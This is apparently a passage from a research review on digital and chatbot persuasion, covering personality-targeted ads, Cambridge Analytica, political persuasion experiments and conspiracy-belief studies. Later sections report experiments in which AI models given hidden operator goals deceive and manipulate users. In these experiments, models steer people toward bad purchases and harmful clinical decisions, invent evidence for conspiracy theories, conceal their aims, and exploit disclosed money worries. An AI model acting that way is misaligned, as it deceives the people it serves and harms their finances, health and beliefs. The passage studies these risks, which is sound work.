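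Epstein has drawn a much bolder conclusion, published in ProMarket, that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this claim because they measure how a biased ranking affects someone who has just used it. The claim also requires that Google's rankings favour one candidate, that voters don't hear enough from other sources to cancel the effect, and that the effect lasts until they vote.

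Shops use the arrangement of a page in a similar way. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used an automated browser to visit about 11,000 shopping websites and found manipulative designs on 11% of them. Some sites had countdown timers that ran out without the offer ending, a tactic that works the same way whether or not the shop knows anything about the customer. Others displayed invented messages about what other customers had just bought, or made people click on something like "No thanks, I like paying full price" to decline a discount. The software examined only text, so it probably missed many cases. The researchers counted the designs but did not measure how many customers fell for them or how they affected sales.

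### Matching advertisements to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether personal data make a message more persuasive by varying how well real Facebook advertisements fit the people who were shown them. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes associated with personality traits. For example, people who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

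The largest experiment showed ads for a British beauty retailer to women presumed to be introverts or extraverts. Some ads were written for introverts and others for extraverts. The ads reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women whose ad matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those whose ad did not. Matched ads led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with 9.8 for mismatched ads, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked on the ad.

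Matching ads to personality also increased installs in two smaller experiments. People were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app after seeing a matching ad, although the difference was clear only among those low in openness. The other experiment advertised a puzzle game whose typical players were introverted. An ad about winding down after a hard day led 0.37% of people to install it, against 0.32% for the company's usual ad.

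In the beauty campaign, each purchase cost about £8 in advertising with matched ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. It is less certain whether the wording persuaded anyone, because Facebook does not show ads at random. Its software shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond.

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical landscaper who compares an ad about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. The platform shows the second ad mostly to people who care about nature. If that ad does better, its message may be more persuasive, or nature lovers might have responded well to any ad from this landscaper. The landscaper cannot tell which, because the platform does not reveal how it chose the viewers. The difference in audiences can even make the worse ad look better.

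Such differences between audiences are common. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared ads on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. They compared the viewers of each ad on characteristics such as age, sex and online activity, and 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, only 0.16% of the differences were that large. Most of the researchers work for Meta, which regards the uneven audiences as a useful feature because advertisers want to know how an ad will perform in normal use.

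Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised this objection to the personality experiments in 2018. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. Each type of ad did sell more to the group it was written for, which fits their theory. But the software may have shown the matched ads to people who were readier to buy, and the experiments had no group without ads to show how many women would have bought anyway. Which explanation is right matters little to a shop that only wants sales, but it matters to any claim that data can steer people, because finding people who are already inclined to buy is different from changing their minds.

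### Cambridge Analytica

The most famous claim of this kind came from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that grew out of the British firm SCL and had money from the American investor Robert Mercer. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality test through an app. About 270,000 people installed it, many of them for a small payment. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends without asking the friends. Facebook later estimated that Kogan's app may have gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used their likes to estimate their personalities, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done, and passed the results to SCL, against Facebook's rules. Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, although he thinks psychological targeting is effective.

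Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in New York in September 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Its clients included the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. Facebook had learned from a newspaper report in December 2015 about the data on its users, and accepted assurances that the companies involved had deleted them. In March 2018 a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, Christopher Wylie, told the press about the data, and the company closed within two months.

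Regulators found serious privacy violations. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, then the legal maximum. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for wider privacy failures. It also ruled that year that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users by telling them it would not collect their names.

In a letter to Parliament in 2020, the Information Commissioner reported that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. The company claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, which the Commissioner thought may have been an exaggeration. Some of its staff doubted what it was saying publicly.

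There are good reasons to doubt that Cambridge Analytica changed many votes. Cruz lost the Republican nomination, and Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital advertising, said the campaign had not used the personality profiles. Reports that one of the 2016 campaigns used such profiles to keep opponents from voting are uncertain, according to Matz and colleagues. Kogan later said his scores were too inaccurate to be of much use for targeting individuals. This is plausible given the correlations in published research, though he also had an interest in playing the matter down. Above all, nobody compared voters who saw the company's messages with similar voters who did not, so neither Nix's boasts nor the scandal that followed is good evidence of how many votes it changed.

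### What campaigns and targeting achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact from a campaign has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact months before the vote did persuade some people, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they made an effort to identify persuadable voters. Contact had more effect in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

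Kalla and Broockman had much more evidence about visits, phone calls and letters than about online advertising, so their result doesn't rule out an effect from online ads, though it makes a large one less plausible. The result also fits with the search-ranking experiments, in which people changed their minds readily about unfamiliar foreign politicians and much less about candidates they knew.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues tested more directly how much personal data add to persuasion. Microtargeting means sending different political messages to small groups of people based on what the sender knows about them. The researchers first showed many messages to survey participants and used the results to predict which message would work best on which kind of person. In a new experiment, some people then received the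 message predicted to persuade them most, while others received either the message that had worked best overall or one picked at random.

When every message was about the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. That is a large relative gain on a small effect, and it appeared mainly for one of the two policies tested. The study found no sign that using more than one characteristic of each person improved the results further. Targeting helped less when it was used to choose which policy to talk about. A campaign may therefore gain something from knowing one relevant fact about each voter, but these results don't show that it needs 5,000 facts.

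### What a conversation adds

All these messages were fixed before anyone saw them. An advertisement written for introverts cannot be adjusted to a particular introvert's reasons for not being interested, and a search engine that ranks one candidate's pages first still lists the rival's pages further down. A chatbot can ask what is holding someone back, answer that objection and try another argument if the first fails. It can also leave out the alternative altogether, as the phone company's chatbot left out the price. And it has less need to guess people's traits from their taste in music, because users tell it about their debts, illnesses and quarrels.

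These reasons make it reasonable to expect conversation to influence politics and purchases more than advertising does, but Cambridge Analytica's clients also had a plausible explanation of why so much data must give them power over voters. A chatbot that remembers everything about a user may be no more persuasive than one that has no data on them. Only experiments that vary the personal data, as Shen and colleagues did with their participants' profiles, can show whether it makes a chatbot more persuasive.

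## Changing political and factual beliefs in conversation

Conversation with a chatbot usually changes opinions more than a fixed message does, at least when researchers pay people to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared British adults who read a 200-word argument written by a language model with others who discussed a political issue with the same model. Discussion with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its written argument, a difference of 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%, or 3.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages on controversial American issues. The British experiments are probably the better guide to a difference of about three points because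 they were so large.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Those experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, drew 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 people. Nineteen models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

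Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

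The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them most likely comes from how OpenAI trained the later one. The researchers would expect about as large a gap from a model with a hundred times the computing power.

To make chatbots more persuasive, researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a program that predicted how far a reply would shift the user's view. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one it rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large developer's permission or safeguards.

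The models also received one of eight instructions. The instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Appeals to the user's moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction, as was deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen at length and exchange personal stories.

Most of the successful methods put more checkable claims into the conversation. Each additional claim went with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the set-ups. These methods also tended to make the claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated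 15.9 points. It made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a chatbot that has to provide a huge number of facts will run out of sound ones and turn to weaker ones.

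A later contest with human experts supports this explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots by 4.6 points more. But a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a chatbot produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a chatbot to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Because the restriction also made the replies shorter and slower, the drop in claims may not be the only reason the chatbot lost its advantage. All the contests were in writing, and a good canvasser might do better face to face.

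Participants' impressions were a poor guide to accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Voters and candidates

In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change people's views of candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans, asked them to rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. After about six minutes, Harris voters who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot had moved almost 4 points towards him, according to Science News, and Trump voters who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot about 2.3 points towards her. People whose chatbot argued for their own candidate changed little.

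The effects were larger in other votes. Before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved people about 10 points towards the candidate they liked less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports effects of 10 points or more from conversations about a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect may have been smaller in the 2024 US presidential race because few Americans can have been undecided about Trump by then. The search-ranking experiments likewise had much more effect on people who did not know the candidates.

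Vargiu and Nai compare these results with advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin's study instead measured support on a scale, and its participants seldom moved far enough to change how they planned to vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. This may have made some of them wary.

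Facts and evidence worked best here too, and conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents, although all of them were instructed to stick to the facts. An operator therefore cannot ensure that a chatbot campaigns truthfully just by instructing it to do so in the system prompt.

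### For and against conspiracy theories

The most promising use of persuasive chatbots is to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The chatbot could answer the specific evidence each of the 2,190 participants gave for their theory, which few people have the knowledge or patience to do.

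Other researchers have repeated the result under different conditions. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) obtained it when participants thought the chatbot was human, so it does not depend on people trusting a machine (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed even though people recognise them as AI (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

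Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether conversation with a chatbot also reduces belief in new conspiracy theories, before anyone has had time to gather evidence against them. They ran one study within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, with 472 participants, and another within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. All participants held conspiratorial views of the event. The conversation reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else, and by about 6 points compared with a sheet of known facts. In the Trump case, where little was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until more was known.

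Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read the transcripts of the 2024 experiment and found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in their theory. One told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Belief can fall on average even when some participants come away thinking that the chatbot was naive.

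The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally biased. The experiments had no control group, but in earlier work people who talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject hardly changed their belief.

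The truth had one advantage in producing large changes in belief, which the averages don't show. In the first of the four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing true facts. Differences between developers were even larger. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, lowering belief by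 14 points.

### Influence without false claims or open argument

The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect but did not remove it. Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 5 points. Rand said in a statement carried by AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The chatbot picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, much as the phone company's chatbot left out the price.

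A writing assistant can influence its users without addressing them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested text as they wrote and was set to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's slant affected the opinions in the posts. It also affected the writers' own views, according to a survey afterwards. The writers may have come to believe what they had just written.

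Slanted assistance also affects readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from leading models. The help distorted how readers perceived the writers' views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes directional biases in nine models that drafted or polished social media posts on contested topics. LinkedIn already offers a polishing feature of this kind, and people who would never ask a chatbot how to vote may well use such tools.

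### From the laboratory to society

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 10 points in an experiment could decide an election only if people also talked politics with it, paid attention to it, did not encounter the other side's arguments, kept their new opinion and acted on it. Where these conditions are only partly met, the reductions multiply, so a large effect in the laboratory can become very small by election day.

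Many people talk to chatbots, but seldom about elections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of these conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%.

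Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues against alarm in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts the experimental results but considers persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

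However, the owner of a popular chatbot already has people's attention and can have the chatbot raise the subject itself. Velez and colleagues tested this by building their own chatbot service, recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and letting them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had the hidden goal of arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it found a natural opening. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this goal, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

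Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Hidden persuasion raised support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation raised it by 21 points. Across nine trials, conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

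There were fewer opportunities to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the group with the hidden goal had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. The service was also paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

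Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to bring up basic income had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. The likely reason is that users paid little attention to the subject. A user who has asked about a household budget reads a sentence or two on basic income and moves on, whereas participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss the subject for several minutes. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

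This result supports Simon but is not conclusive. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and its models had no special training in persuasion. Even so, users rated the service as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but also lose more customers. Participants also knew from the start that they might see persuasive material, which ordinary users would not expect.

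Exposure to opposing arguments matters a great deal, because correction works. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation rebutted the false claims of the chatbot that had argued for a theory. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to below its level before the experiment. The correction may also spread further than the falsehood. The share of people who would post against the theory rose by 22 percentage points after a debunking conversation, while the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points after a conversation that promoted it.

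A chatbot made these corrections immediately and told people they had been misled. Outside an experiment, somebody has to notice the slant first. Election campaigns supply opposing arguments, but the other side can't respond to what a chatbot says in a private conversation. Warnings may help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found in two studies with 3,208 participants that a short notice about models being set up to persuade reduced the models' influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased.

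New opinions fade, although not always quickly. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about a third remained in Lin's American study. In the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even 1.9 points is evidence that participants had not merely given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Daily use of a chatbot could renew a fading effect, but Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in the effect across their weekly surveys.

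Chatbots can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. In the contest with human experts, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. A chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

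Signing a petition takes little effort, and changes in opinion led to action less directly than the argument assumes. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but among the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to get its supporters to vote than to convert its opponents, and experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this.

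### From points to votes

A worked example shows how much a chatbot's effect on an election depends on how many users it reaches and how quickly the persuasion fades. Suppose 4 million of a state's 10 million voters use the same chatbot, whose operator has told it to favour one of two candidates. Half of the users it reaches initially support the rival, and only they can change. The example treats the 100-point scale as a percentage chance of voting for the favoured candidate, so a 4-point shift among 100 people yields 4 votes. This is generous, because Lin's participants rarely changed their voting plans. Each switched vote changes the margin by two.

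| Assumption or result | Cautious | Middle | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who discuss the election with it | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Rival's supporters reached | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Immediate shift, in points | 2.3 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of shift left on election day | 15% | One third | All |
| Votes switched | About 70 | About 1,300 | 50,000 |
| Change in margin | About 140 | About 2,700 | 100,000 |

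The shifts come from Lin's experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the first two decay rates come from the follow-ups after several months and after one month. The figures for reach are guesses, and they matter most because they differ by a factor of 25 between the outer columns, compared with about 4 for the shifts and less than 7 for the decay. In the alarming case, the margin changes by one percentage point, which would decide many close elections. But that case requires a million people to discuss the election with the chatbot just before they vote, and nobody on the other side to do the same.

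Hidden persuasion could reach every user. If the 1-point gain that Velez and colleagues estimated applied to the 2 million users on the opposing side of a ballot proposal, 20,000 votes would switch, far more than in the middle column. Applying their confidence interval, however, gives a range from a loss of 32,000 votes to a gain of 74,000. A tiny effect on everyone could outweigh a large effect on the few who ask about politics, but even an experiment with 3,160 people is too small to tell whether the tiny effect exists.

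## Personalisation and the use of disclosed weaknesses

A chatbot with enough information about its users could give each one the argument most likely to persuade them. Researchers use "personalisation" to mean at least three practices, and the evidence for each is different. A chatbot can tailor its message to demographic facts such as age, sex or political party. It can also tailor it to the user's personality, inferred from their writing or taken from a questionnaire. Or it can use something the user has just confided.

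Suppose the phone company wants its chatbot to sell Plus to a retired man. The chatbot could tailor its pitch to his age by mentioning video calls with grandchildren, or to a cautious personality by stressing the fixed price. But if he writes that his wife died last month and he can't face any paperwork, it could reply that with Plus he won't have to think about his phone for two years. Advertisers have long been able to buy or guess a customer's age and temperament, but they rarely learn that he is grieving while he is deciding whether to buy.

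### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Sandra Matz led the 2017 experiments with personality-matched advertisements. In 2024 she and her colleagues published studies of messages that ChatGPT had written for people with particular personality traits, political leanings or moral values. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were more persuasive than generic ones. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. The model was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent, such as age, education and party.

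Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, using each reader's demographic and political details. These messages were not reliably more persuasive than untargeted ones from the same model. In the much larger British experiments of 2025, personalisation added only 0.4 points to the effect of a conversation. Jiang and colleagues mention the conflict between the earlier findings in their review of the field but do not try to resolve it.

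The findings differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Salvi's best-known result, an increase of about 81% in the odds of agreement, compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human opponent, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has without the data. Matz and her colleagues relied largely on people's own ratings of the messages, and a message can seem well suited to someone without changing their mind. Hackenburg and Margetts compared people's opinions after they had read targeted or untargeted messages from the same model, which tests the effect of the data more directly.

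Personalisation may also work better for some subjects than for others. An advertisement can praise a phone's camera to one person and its battery to another, but the best argument for a policy is often the same for most readers. In a conversation, a list of demographic facts can add only what the user has not already revealed.

Sample size probably explains some of the remaining difference between studies. Small studies can detect only large effects, so the effects they report tend to be overestimates. An experiment with 900 people could not detect a gain of 0.4 points. Demographic tailoring probably adds little to a good political argument. Tailoring to personality may be more useful for selling things, but the evidence for that is weaker.

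### Advisers with a profile and a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots each user's personality profile and, in some cases, a hidden reason to exploit it. The 233 participants each considered three imaginary decisions. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop, and others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

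Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. The bad purchases were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The bad ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

GPT-4o played every adviser. The neutral version had instructions to serve the user. The second had a scoring rule that gave 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the good one. It also had instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with the user's personality. The third had the same goal as the second and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

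With the hidden goal alone, people moved to a bad option in 61.4% of the financial decisions, compared with 28.3% with the neutral adviser. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. These counts include people who switched from one bad option to another, which helps explain why the rates were high even with the neutral adviser. The neutral adviser also improved nearly a third of the financial decisions, while the adviser with the hidden goal improved only 5.3%, so its users missed out on help they would otherwise have had.

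The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the published results as a five- to eightfold rise in the odds of preferring the inferior option, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) described this as people choosing badly "about five to eight times more often", but in the preprint's data the rate of bad switches roughly doubled for purchases and tripled for emotional problems.

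Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but it made participants more likely to notice signs of an ulterior motive. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of those whose adviser had the list mentioned such signs without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the goal. Most participants in both groups still found their adviser helpful.

All three advisers had the personality profiles, so Sabour and colleagues cannot tell whether the profiles made any difference. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a bad purchase. But the researchers examined many traits, and several of the other associations they discuss could easily be due to chance.

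Other experiments suggest that a model with a hidden goal can mislead users who aren't gullible. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions on anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one steering towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% under the first set and 49% under the second. Clinical experience gave no clear protection, and only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering.

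Experts also defer to an AI agent that argues honestly. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an agent. At each step, the agent favoured one of two defensible methods, chosen by a coin flip. The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time, and when they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments.

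It is less certain that Sabour's participants would have spent their own money so badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed the donations. The researchers had promised not to deceive participants, so the experiment does not test the effect of a hidden goal. It does show that people can value a conversation about money without changing what they do with it.

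### What a customer confides

Jiang and colleagues wrote pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, to isolate the effect of disclosing a weakness. In one pair, the customer says either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". The other pairs vary whether the customer is anxious or calm, knows the subject or doesn't, and has family and friends or nobody to talk to.

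The researchers put these sentences into 540 everyday decisions in 12 areas of life, including health, housing and travel, and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. For each model, they kept only the decisions where at least 80% of its clear answers favoured the same option when it had no goal. They then had the model promote the other option.

The model told to promote the $150 voucher over the $420 refund used the airline customer's shortage of money to argue for the voucher. It wrote, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" the voucher. The argument is absurd, since the voucher is worth $270 less and won't pay the rent. But it sounds considerate, and a worried customer may notice the sympathy before comparing the amounts.

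Jiang and colleagues call a reply exploitative if at least one sentence uses the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option, decide at once or stop asking other people. Sympathy alone does not count, nor does explaining the costs.

Counting exploitative replies would not show that a model targets weakness, because it might use anything a customer mentions. It could tell someone with plenty of money that they can afford to take the voucher and save themselves the trouble of a refund. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences, which compares two changes:

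τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the share of replies that exploit the vulnerable statement, and C is the share that exploit its opposite, the control. The subscript 1 means that the operator has set a goal, and 0 means that it has not. In an invented example, setting the voucher goal raises exploitation from 2% to 30% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 15% for those who are not. The changes are 28 and 14 points, so τ is 14 percentage points. Subtracting V₀ and C₀ removes the exploitation that occurs without a goal, and subtracting the control's change removes the model's general readiness to use personal remarks in a sales pitch. τ is therefore the extra exploitation that the goal causes when the customer is vulnerable.

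The open-source models pushed the operator's option in 54.1% of replies when given the plain goal sentence. The rate rose to 62.5% when the system prompt called the goal company policy, and to 69.3% when the prompt offered 100 points for success and told the model to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears. Google's Gemini models followed the plain goal sentence in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. GPT-6.1-sol was the only model that almost never complied.

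These are the targeting effects in percentage points, first with the plain goal sentence and then with an added instruction to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser:

| Customer's situation | Open models, plain goal | Open models, concealed goal | Closed models, plain goal | Closed models, concealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 6.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Short of money | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 14.9 |
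| Knows little | −3.4 | −0.7 | −6.8 | −1.5 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

With the plain goal, the effects for anxiety and lack of money are far too large to be chance. For the open models, the confidence intervals are 5.2 to 8.2 points for anxiety and 8.3 to 12.4 points for lack of money. Telling the open models to conceal the goal sharply reduced their overall push rate, to 26.2%, and ended the targeting of anxiety, but it did not reduce the targeting of customers who were short of money.

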